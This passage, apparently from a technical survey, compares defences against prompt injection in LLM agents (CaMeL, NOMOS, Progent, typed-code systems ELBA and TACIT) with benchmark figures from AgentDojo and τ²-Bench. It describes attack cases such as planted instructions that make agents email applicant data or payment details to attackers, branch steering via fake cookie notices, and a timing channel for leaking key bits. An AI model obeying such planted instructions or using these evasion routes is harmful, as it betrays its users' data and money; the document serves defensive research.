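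Attack success fell to zero in all three cases, but only the first two agents stayed about as useful as before. A false number can still do harm, as when an attacker writes most of a product's reviews and so controls the median. Jacob and colleagues also argue that a number can't carry an instruction. An integer of unlimited size could in principle encode a sentence, but the privileged model would have to decode and obey it. A designer can rule this out by limiting the range, say to whole numbers from 1 to 5.

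### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, adds a check on data to the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and derived values inherit these labels. Before each tool call, fixed code checks the labels against a policy. In the shop, Ann's address would be labeled as readable only by Ann and the staff. If an instruction in Ben's message led the quarantined model to include the address in a reply to Ben, the code would block the call.

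*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents in which one agent hands out tasks to others, with 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates without CaMeL were 36.1% and 24.6%. Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 1.5% to zero, and GPT-5.5's was zero even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that it could resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

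The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its plan pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well. No attack succeeded after Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data between agents through separate fields and had the interpreter reject any instruction that contained data from a tool.

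The drawback is that the privileged model has to fix its plan before the tools return any results. If the result of one call shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent adds it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the plan. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate fields lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points.

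An attacker can also influence which path the plan takes. In the shop's plan, a complaint worded to make `classify` return "damaged" produces a refund, which is a legitimate step. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, whose plans routinely look for a cookie notice and close it. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, didn't reliably stop such attacks. CaMeL's policies help little here because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

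Planning ahead is also much harder on a screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, a single plan succeeded on 28% of 109 tasks, and at least one of five plans succeeded on 57%. Better planning models should raise these figures, since the quality of the planner mattered more than which model operated the screen.

The labels can also be incomplete. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter may miss influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a plan sets `priority` to "normal" and changes it to "high" only if the customer's message mentions a lawyer. If the message doesn't mention one, the change never runs and `priority` keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the message.

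CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it has no natural way to state a rule about a whole sequence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add one. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a program called a model checker tests every path before any tool runs. The shop could write its rule about changed cards as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{card changed earlier})$$

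where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every path". If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model can use it to repair the plan. The diagram allows any loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also covers only one plan at a time. An attacker who changes the card today and asks for the refund tomorrow would get past this rule unless the shop's software carries the history over.

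### From a written policy to rules on arguments

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent. A gate that checks arguments can go in front of an existing one, but somebody has to write its rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that produces such rules from a company's written policy:

1. Fixed code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times.
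3. Fixed code checks each proposed rule against the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote over the five runs then removes rules that appeared too rarely.
4. Fixed code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Rules can block a call *while* a condition holds or *until* one holds. At runtime, the gate checks these conditions using only tool results and what the user wrote, never the agent's own statements. If an injection leads the agent to treat a payment as approved by the user, the gate still doesn't register an approval. The gate is deterministic and decides in microseconds.

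Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. Its banking section has 16 user tasks and nine attack goals. AgentDojo comes with no written policy, so they wrote one page themselves, and the compiler turned it into three rules:

| The gate blocks | Attack goals it stopped |
|---|---|
| A payment to anyone whom the user hasn't named and who isn't in the transaction history | 7 |
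| A new password that the user didn't supply | 1 |
| Any change if the user hasn't asked for one | 1 |

Three rules are enough because most of the goals differ only in ways the gate doesn't check. Two goals are to steal money, one in a single transfer and one in instalments. Five others are to steal information, such as the model of the user's phone, by having the agent write it in the subject line of a payment. All seven need a payment to the attacker's account. More generally, let $\pi(x)$ be the set of the gate's conditions that the final call of attack $x$ has to meet. If two attacks have the same $\pi(x)$, the gate blocks both or allows both, so the number of rules needed depends on the number of different sets, not on the number of attacks or wordings.

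In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's text with an instruction to send a payment to another account and mention the user's music streaming service. The agent called `send_money` with the subject "Spotify Premium", but the gate blocked the call because the user had never named the recipient and the recipient wasn't in the history.

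Yu and colleagues ran every combination of task and goal twice, which gives 288 pairs. Without the gate, the attacker succeeded in 134 of them, or 46.5%. With the gate, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 pairs, the gate refused it every time, and no attack succeeded.

Even so, in 8 of the 288 pairs the injection made the agent pay someone by mistake. One attack goal is a payment that mentions the account number of a friend with whom the user recently had pizza. In these pairs the agent sent the money to the friend instead of the attacker, or in one case perhaps to another known payee. The gate allowed this because the recipient was in the transaction history. The eight payments totaled only $710, but with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 11 of 140 pairs had such payments, totaling $41,250. AgentDojo counts these as failed attacks because the attacker gained nothing, but the user still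 lost the money.

An attacker might also send the user a small payment to get into the history and become a known counterparty. Yu and colleagues point out this weakness. AgentDojo's attacks can't exploit it because they can only edit the text of existing records.

The cost in legitimate work varies enormously between AgentDojo's four sections:

| Section | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Tasks completed when there was no attack, without and with the gate |
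|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, given the few tasks. The loss on Slack, a workplace chat service, makes the agent nearly useless. Ordinary tasks there include opening a link that a colleague posted and sending a summary to a channel found in the workspace. A rule that allows only targets the user has named can't distinguish these tasks from an attack. The banking agent has the same problem with the bill in the file. The genuine bill's account number also appears only there, so the gate blocks the payment.

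### Where the permission comes from

Progent, an earlier system, also checks tool names and arguments with fixed rules. In its automatic version, a language model writes the rules afresh for each task from the user's request, and may update them during the task. Yu and colleagues ran this version on the same banking tasks, with the same open model, Gemma-4-26B, as the agent:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
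|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without saying whom to pay. The rules derived from those requests couldn't specify the recipient, so they allowed payments to the attacker's account. The bank's general policy restricts recipients however the user words the request.

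NOMOS's developers ran the comparison. They also wrote the banking policy and revised it once after seeing how it affected tasks without attacks. Progent's developers report better results from their own tests, where successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% under automatic rules and to zero under rules written by hand. The explanation for the 12 failures is still convincing, because it follows from the information the two systems have about the recipient.

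### Rules that don't work as written

Many of the rules that the language model first proposed for NOMOS could not have worked. Yu and colleagues compiled the policies of an airline and a retailer from τ²-Bench, the test of customer-service agents. Before any repairs, the checks in step 3 found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%).

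The retailer's policy, for example, tells the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Other rules depended on an argument that the guarded tool doesn't have. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

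The checks find rules that can't function, but not rules that misstate the policy. One airline rule blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. In the travel section of AgentDojo, the policy required the user to have requested a calendar event's title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change, which let one attack add an event to the calendar.

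The compiler can also fail to produce a rule for a clause. With the gate on, the share of changes that broke the retailer's policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, which left 40 violations. Of these, 21 came under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, and one of those clauses limits where a refund may go. The shop doesn't depend on such a rule because its `refund_order` action has no recipient parameter, but it still depends on the code that looks up the card.

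### What the agent writes

The shop's agent also has `reply_to_customer`, whose main argument is free text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injection can leak data in a plausible message. Restricting the recipient only sometimes helps. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel tests, the user asked the agent to email a particular address, and an injection added the user's passport and credit card numbers to the message. The gate allowed the email because the user had named the address.

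Some attacks need no tool call, so a gate on tool calls can't stop them. In the travel section with Gemma-4-26B, four of the five attacks that succeeded against the gate aimed to make the agent recommend a place in its answer.

Misuse through text is harder still to prevent by restricting tools. A dishonest clerk could ask the shop's agent to write a convincing notice telling customers to pay an overdue fee into the clerk's account. The agent could write it even with every tool removed, and the clerk could send it from a private address. When the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a chemical weapon, the remaining defences are the model's refusal and a learned filter on its output.

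The shop could limit replies to a set of templates, such as `send_reply(template, order)`, with code filling in the names and dates. The agent can't then leak an address that no template includes, or make a promise that nobody approved. But it also can't answer unusual questions, and answering them is probably why the shop wanted a language model. As a compromise, the shop could use templates for anything that contains personal data and free text for the rest, provided the model writing the free text has no access to the data.

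Untrusted text can also do harm later. Santos-Grueiro would let an agent copy it into a comment or a note as plain data, but would treat it as untrusted again when another program with tools reads it. In the shop, the customer's agent might copy a complaint into an order's notes, along with the planted instruction to delete another customer's record. The instruction does nothing until a staff agent that has `delete_customer` opens the order.

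## Languages in which an agent cannot write an unauthorised program

Suppose the shop's manager asks a staff agent to refund every order that arrived more than a week late. With `find_order` and `refund_order` as separate tools, the agent might need hundreds of calls, and the model would have to read every result. An agent that can write code could do the job with one short loop. Many agents now work this way, but a tool that runs any code is as open-ended as a command line.

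A designer can let the agent write code but restrict the language it writes in. Software then checks each program before running it and rejects any that uses something the program wasn't given. Two research systems from 2026 do this with a type checker, a standard part of many programming languages.

### Types, effects and purity

A *type* describes the kind of value that an expression produces, such as a whole number (`Int`) or a piece of text (`String`). A function's type states what it takes and what it returns. In Haskell, the language that Zhou and colleagues use, two simple functions have these types:

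```
factorial :: Int -> Int
length    :: String -> Int
```

A type checker reads a program without running it and checks that every function receives the kind of value it accepts. It rejects `factorial "hello"` because `factorial` takes a number.

An *effect* is an interaction with something outside the computation, such as reading a file or sending a message. In most languages, a function's type doesn't show its effects, so a Python function that returns a number may also delete a folder. A *pure* function has no effects and only computes a result from its arguments. In a pure language such as Haskell, any function with effects must show them in its type. For example, `system` runs a command on the computer, so its result type begins with `IO`, for input and output.

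If a program carries out even one step with an `IO` type, the whole program has an `IO` type, and Haskell's safe subset has no function that turns an `IO Int` back into an `Int`. A program of type `Int` therefore can't access any files.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a public calculator that has a language model write a program of type `Int` for each request. An attacker asks the model to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that runs the delete command and returns 120, that program has type `IO Int`, so the type checker rejects it before it runs. The developer doesn't need to list dangerous commands or even anticipate file deletion.

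Full Haskell has a few ways to bypass its type system, including a function that hides an effect from the type. A compiler setting called Safe Haskell removes them.

### A bibliography without invented entries

Most agents need some effects. Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that searches the research literature and writes a bibliography file. Every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer has written three functions, which search DBLP, fetch a paper's record, and append a record to the file. A user wants the earliest paper on a topic.

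With an unrestricted interpreter, the agent can write a program that fetches all the matching records and picks the one with the earliest year. But it could also bypass the developer's function for writing to the file and call the standard `writeFile` function with an entry that the model made up.

The developer could instead remove the interpreter and offer a fixed list of tools. One of them, `fetchAndAppend`, takes a paper's identifier, fetches the record and writes it to the file. The agent can't use it to add an invented entry, because the call has no field for one. But the agent also can't write code to compare the dates, so the model has to read the records one by one.

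Typed code avoids both problems. In simplified form, the developer gives the three functions these types:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's identifier, and the square brackets mean a list. `BibIO` is an effect that the developer has defined, and the agent can produce it only through these functions. `Trusted Bib` is a record in a wrapper that the agent's code can't create. The developer requires the agent's program to have type `BibIO ()`, where `()` means that it returns no value. The program can sort and filter freely, since pure computation is always allowed, but the checker rejects every way of writing an invented entry:

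| What the program tries | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|
| Write the entry with `writeFile` | `writeFile` has the effect `IO`, and the program may only have the effect `BibIO` |
| Pass the entry to `appendToBibFile` | The entry is a `String`, and the function takes a `Trusted Bib` |
| Put the entry in a `Trusted` wrapper | The library hides the function that makes the wrapper |

Zhou and colleagues' software, ELBA, handles a request in three steps:

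1. It sends the model the request, the available functions and the required type.
2. The model writes a program, and the type checker checks it.
3. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Otherwise the program runs.

The program can also call the model again, so the agent can, for instance, look at the first search result before deciding what to do next. CaMeL, by contrast, has to plan every path in advance. A subagent called from a `BibIO` program must also write a `BibIO` program or, if its parent requires it, one with a stricter type, such as a type that allows no effects.

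Zhou and colleagues had an ELBA agent and an ordinary agent with a web search tool write bibliographies on 100 topics. Both used Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, and the ELBA agent in none of 925. The ordinary agent also used about 65 times as many input tokens. But the agents differed in their sources as well as their types, because the ELBA agent had DBLP's records and the ordinary agent wrote citations from search results and memory. An agent with `fetchAndAppend` would probably have avoided invented entries too, so the test shows that the typed design works, but not that it beats a fixed tool list.

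### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the model

Zhou and colleagues also prove a general theorem. Let $\text{traces}(e)$ be the set of all sequences of tool calls with visible effects that a program $e$ can produce. A type $t$ enforces a property $P$ if every program of that type has the property:

$$\vdash e : t \implies P(\text{traces}(e))$$

The theorem states that if this holds for ordinary programs in a language, it also holds for programs that call a model, provided the software type-checks whatever the model writes. The proof replaces each call to the model with an ordinary function that requests a program from the model, checks it and runs it if it passes. The model's program may contain further calls to the model, so the proof replaces those too, starting with the most deeply nested. The theorem assumes a limit on the depth of nesting. The result is an ordinary program with the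 same type and the same traces, so the language's existing guarantee covers it.

The proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of programs, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. However, the theorem carries over only the guarantees that the language already gives. It also applies only if the developer writes the rest of the application in that language, including the code that handles retries.

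### Rules that need a check at runtime

Some rules depend on values that don't exist until the program runs. ELBA's file library replaces file names with unforgeable `Path` values, so a program that tries to read a file using the text `"/etc/passwd"` fails the type check. But a program can extend a `Path` it holds with text, and the resulting path might lead out of the permitted folder through a link. The library therefore has to follow links at runtime and reject any path that ends outside the folder.

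Zhou and colleagues' main security test also relied on runtime checks, using an existing Haskell library called LIO. LIO labels the running program with the sources whose data may have influenced it. If the program reads a page from an unknown website, LIO adds that website to the label. When the program tries to send a message, LIO compares the label with the policy for that action and raises an error if the program has read something too untrustworthy. This check is a deterministic gate, and the types prevent the agent's code from bypassing it.

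The test used AgentDojo's Slack section, which combines 21 user tasks with five attacks. All four models resisted the ordinary attacks in all 105 combinations even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated an attack that always reaches its target. In ELBA, a subagent reads each piece of outside data, and its prompt normally contains a task followed by the data. Zhou and colleagues modified the software to remove the task whenever the data contained a planted instruction, leaving only the data in the prompt. They ran each combination seven times per model, for 735 runs with policies and 735 without.

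| Model | Injections resisted, without and with policies | Tasks completed, without and with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 → 735 | 523 → 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 → 735 | 557 → 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 → 735 | 558 → 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 → 735 | 494 → 294 |

AgentDojo scored 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and counted the attacks as resisted. Their policies allow an agent to open a fixed address if it hasn't yet read anything sensitive, since the request then reveals nothing.

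The policies cut the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. The attacks weren't the main cause, since even without them the agents completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. Slack tasks often require the agent to read something untrusted and then act on it, which is also why the NOMOS gate did so badly there. CaMeL did worse than ELBA, completing only 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on, but ELBA took about three times as long to run.

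Zhou and colleagues point out that a strict check can still be useful when a person is available, because the software can let through everything that passes and ask the person only about the rest. In the shop, staff might then approve a few unusual refunds a day instead of all of them.

### Secrets that an agent can process but not see

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem. An agent has to summarise confidential contracts, but it runs on an outside company's model, which must not receive them. A sandbox doesn't help, because the agent needs permission both to read the contracts and to send text to the model, and it leaks a contract by reading it and then sending its text.

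In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala. Functions in Scala may have effects, but in TACIT a program needs a capability, an unforgeable reference, to use a file or the network. An experimental feature called *capture checking* records in each value's type which capabilities that value holds. If `f` is a file, then these two functions have different types:

| Function | Type |
|---|---|
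| `(s: String) => f.write(s)` | `String ->{f} Unit` |
| `(s: String) => s.toUpperCase` | `String -> String` |

The braces list the capabilities the function can use, and an arrow without braces means the function is pure. (`Unit` means it returns nothing useful.) A program can't hide `f` inside another function, because that function's type would also list `f`.

TACIT puts the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can't open the wrapper, but it can pass a function to an operation called `map`, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions, so the function can transform the contents but can't send them anywhere. In one run by Odersky and colleagues, an agent read a GitHub key and tried to print it from inside `map`. Printing requires a capability, so the function wasn't pure, and the compiler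 rejected the program.

The agent can summarise the contracts without seeing them:

1. Its program reads the contracts, which arrive in `Classified` wrappers.
2. A pure function finds the differences between them.
3. A separate model that the company trusts reads the differences and writes a summary, which goes back into a wrapper.
4. The program prints the summary. The user's terminal shows the real text, and the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`.

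The trusted model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a contract could at worst spoil the summary. This is the dual-model pattern again, with the compiler enforcing the separation.

Capture checking also limits how long a capability lasts. A program can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects the program if the block returns a value that still holds that access. Another agent in the tests tried to return a list of open files from such a block, and the compiler rejected it.

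### TACIT with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and internal documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injections, which made 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was malicious. Five of these users asked for the secrets directly, and six told a false story, such as claiming to be an administrator in an emergency. The researchers ran all 131 trials with each of two models, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once as plain text. The table shows how many trials ended with a secret in the agent's output.

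| Model and protection | Injections (120) | Malicious users (11) | All trials (131) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain text | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Either model, `Classified` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the leaks came from malicious users, and detecting planted instructions would not have prevented those. But there were only 11 such tasks, and the test counted a leak only if the secret appeared in the agent's output. By design, TACIT shows classified text on a separate channel for the user's terminal. If a dishonest employee can read that channel, the wrapper keeps the secret from the outside model but not from the employee.

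The protection didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with the wrappers and 83.3% without them. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without protection is an artefact of the test. Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

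Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on all four sections of AgentDojo with two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. One of the 1,926 attacks succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counts an attack like this as successful if the other hotel's name appears in the answer. Odersky and colleagues argue that this isn't a flaw in the type system, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That seems right, although the attacker's recommendation did reach the user.

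Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT as comparable to CaMeL in usefulness on AgentDojo, but the differences between the two varied widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, against 81.4% for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64.3% of the travel tasks, against 1.4% for CaMeL. They took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper and give no results for an undefended agent, so the test doesn't show how many attacks TACIT stopped.

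TACIT was compared with normal tool calls on two standard benchmarks to test whether writing typed code makes agents worse at ordinary work. The table shows the share of tasks completed, first with tool calls and then with TACIT.

| Model | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, retail | SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
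| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | not tested |

Typed code helped slightly with customer service, perhaps because the compiler's error messages and the structured results made mistakes easier to correct. The drop on SWE-bench Lite amounts to five of its 300 tasks. But these benchmarks measure only the effect of the language, since they don't restrict what the agent may do with its data. In Zhou and colleagues' Slack test, where the policies did restrict this, the agents completed far fewer tasks. Most of that drop seems to come from the policy, so enforcing the same policy another way would probably cause much of it too.

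### Whether a rejected program is unexpressible or blocked

With typed code, the declared set is the set of all programs that pass the type checker. If no program in that set can write an invented entry to the bibliography, then writing one is unexpressible. The model can still write a program that attempts it, get a type error and try again. This resembles a blocked action because a check refused what the model wrote, but the compiler is rejecting a program outside the declared set, just as a dispatcher returns an error when the model calls an undeclared tool. In both cases, the model can attempt the action but cannot express it in a form the system accepts.

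In TACIT, an agent cannot write a valid program that prints a secret. TACIT also blocks some actions at runtime. For example, if a program requests a file outside the folder it was granted, the library blocks the request. The program is still valid, but one of its steps fails. Most of the protection in the Slack test was blocking of this kind.

If a gate stops the shop's refund program at its 41st order, the first 40 refunds have already gone out. A compiler would instead reject the whole program before any of it ran. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LACUNA*, a related system from the same university as TACIT. A program subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, then returns text where the system requires a number. The subtraction is valid, but the balance stays at 100 because the program never starts.

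Retries are common, and in ordinary use most have nothing to do with security. In *LACUNA*'s test on web research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's programs. TACIT's agents had to retry between 0.3% and 7.9% of their programs on τ²-Bench, often because of slips such as forgetting to write a dollar sign the way Scala requires. As with a dispatcher's fixed table, an attacker gains nothing from retrying if the compiler is correct, but detailed error messages might help an attacker find a bug in the compiler.

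Software can also apply the type rules while the model is still writing. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends constrained decoding to type rules, so that the model can't write a program that breaks them. This may save retries, but it adds little security if a compiler also checks the finished program, because the compiler would reject the same programs.

### What the type checker can't check

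Type checking covers only code written in the language. If a TACIT agent starts an external command, the compiler can't control what that command does, and only a list of permitted commands limits the agent. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. They include `sbt`, which builds Scala projects, among their examples of safe commands. But `sbt` runs code from the project's own files, so an agent that can edit those files could use it to run any program.

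A pure function can also leak information through the time it takes. Inside `map`, a program could loop for ten seconds if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. The agent could then work out the bit from how long the program took, without seeing the key. Odersky and colleagues leave such channels out of scope. They mention the leak of a single bit, but an agent could presumably recover a whole key by repeating the process.

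Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, can also carry information out. According to Scala's reference page *Safe Mode*, they are too common to track in types, so the software that runs the agent's code has to catch them at runtime.

Some library code needs features that agents may not use. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then lets agents call it without checking its contents. The reference page's example is a mail function that asks the user for confirmation before sending anything. If the programmer forgot the confirmation step, the compiler would still accept the function. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, which is short enough to review carefully, but every guarantee depends on it.

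The compiler could also be wrong. *What's in the Box* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs for a simplified model of Scala's capability tracking. Later work proves further properties, but the models in *System Capybara* (2026) still leave out ordinary features such as classes and exceptions. Agents must use safe mode, a restricted version of Scala. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that it gives all the protection they describe.

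Safe mode is also new. An early version of the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, describes a temporary substitute that searched the agent's code for forbidden text patterns. Attackers can often get around this kind of rule by rewording. In the newer version, Glama's *TACIT*, the compiler's safe mode is on by default and runs alongside the pattern search. Both versions advise users to switch off the agent's built-in file, command-line and network tools. An agent that keeps those tools can read the secrets without writing any Scala.

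According to the newer documentation, `Classified` prevents an agent from reading a secret but not from overwriting it. By default, an agent can replace the contents of any protected file, including the one that lists who may log in to the computer, with any text. An administrator can turn off writing to protected files.

A program can pass every check and still be wrong. The bibliography agent might add a genuine DBLP record for an irrelevant paper, and a typed version of the shop's agent could refund the wrong one of Ann's orders. Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent such mistakes, because the type checker only checks that the agent's actions are allowed.

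## Tests that compare withholding tools with detecting attacks

Researchers usually compare an agent that has a new defence with one that has none. This shows whether the defence helps, but not whether a different kind of defence would have helped more. Only a few experiments test a detector and a restriction on tools against the same attacks, and most of those use AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024.

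### AgentDojo's detector and its tool filter

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated office, chat, travel and banking software and wrote 97 tasks for an agent to do in it. They also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Within each of the four suites, they paired every task with every goal:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Pairs |
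|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messages | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

This gives 629 test cases. In each case, AgentDojo puts the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing the task, such as an email or a web page. Fixed code checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as a judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

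In the main attack, the attacker writes a note as if from the user, addressing the model by name and asking it to do the attacker's task first. The attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time.

One of the several defences that come with AgentDojo is a small trained classifier from the company ProtectAI. It reads the output of every tool call and aborts the whole run if it detects an injection. It cut the attack success rate to about 8%.

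Another defence, the tool filter, withholds tools. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model receives the user's request and the full list of tools and picks the ones the task needs, and the agent can use only those. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the model can keep the tool that reads mail and drop the one that sends it. The model may choose badly, but the attacker can't influence the choice, because the model makes it before any of the attacker's text arrives.

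With the tool filter on, 7.5% of attacks succeeded. The filter did well because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to change or send something. Debenedetti and colleagues describe two situations in which it fails. In the first, nobody can choose the tools in advance, because the result of one call determines what the agent has to do next. In the second, which made up 17% of the test cases, the task's tools are also enough for the attack. The shop has this second problem whenever an employee asks the agent to settle a complaint, because the agent needs `refund_order` and so does an attacker who wants a refund.

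These 17% of cases could account for all of the attacks that got through. If attacks succeeded in them at the usual undefended rate and failed everywhere else, the overall rate would be

$$0.17 \times 0.477 \approx 0.081$$

That is close to the 7.5% Debenedetti and colleagues measured. The real successes may have been distributed differently, since the model could also have kept tools that a task didn't need. But the estimate suggests that choosing tools more carefully would not have helped much, and that a designer would also have had to restrict the tools' arguments to get a lower rate.

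The two defences differed much more in their effect on the user's work. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 50.0% of the user's tasks with no defence, 56.3% with the tool filter and 21.1% with the detector. The figure for the detector is lower partly because it aborts the run even when it correctly detects an injection. Anyone who can put text in front of such an agent can therefore stop it from working, even if they can't make it follow their instructions.

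### The same defences in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 give newer figures for these defences. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) recalculated the results for GPT-4o from AgentDojo's published logs, which record complete runs with each defence switched on. Shavit used 76 of the 97 tasks and kept the other 21 for developing a new system. Yu and colleagues ran most of the same defences themselves, but not the classifier, as a comparison for their NOMOS gate. They used only the banking suite, with Gemma-4-26B as the agent.

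| Defence | GPT-4o, four suites: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: benign utility | Gemma, banking: attacks that succeeded | Gemma: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking tool outputs as data | 40.2% | 69.7% | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% | 11.8% | 58.3% |

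The GPT-4o results don't show that either the classifier or the tool filter stops more attacks. Shavit's 95% intervals for attack success largely overlap, at 4.8% to 11.4% with the classifier and 4.0% to 9.3% with the tool filter. The only clear advantage of withholding tools in this comparison is that the agent completes more of its tasks when it isn't under attack. The intervals for this benign utility don't overlap, at 31.6% to 52.6% with the classifier and 59.2% to 80.3% with the tool filter.

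The classifier reduces the agent's utility because false alarms add up over a task, as they did with PIGuard, and here a single false alarm ends the run. With the classifier on, the agent kept about 63% of its normal utility (42.1 divided by 67.1). AgentDojo's runs are typically three to five calls long. With four outputs per task, a false-alarm rate of about 11% per output would be enough to cause this drop, since $0.89^4 \approx 0.63$, if the alarms were independent and nothing else went wrong.

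### Why the tool filter was free in one test and costly in the other

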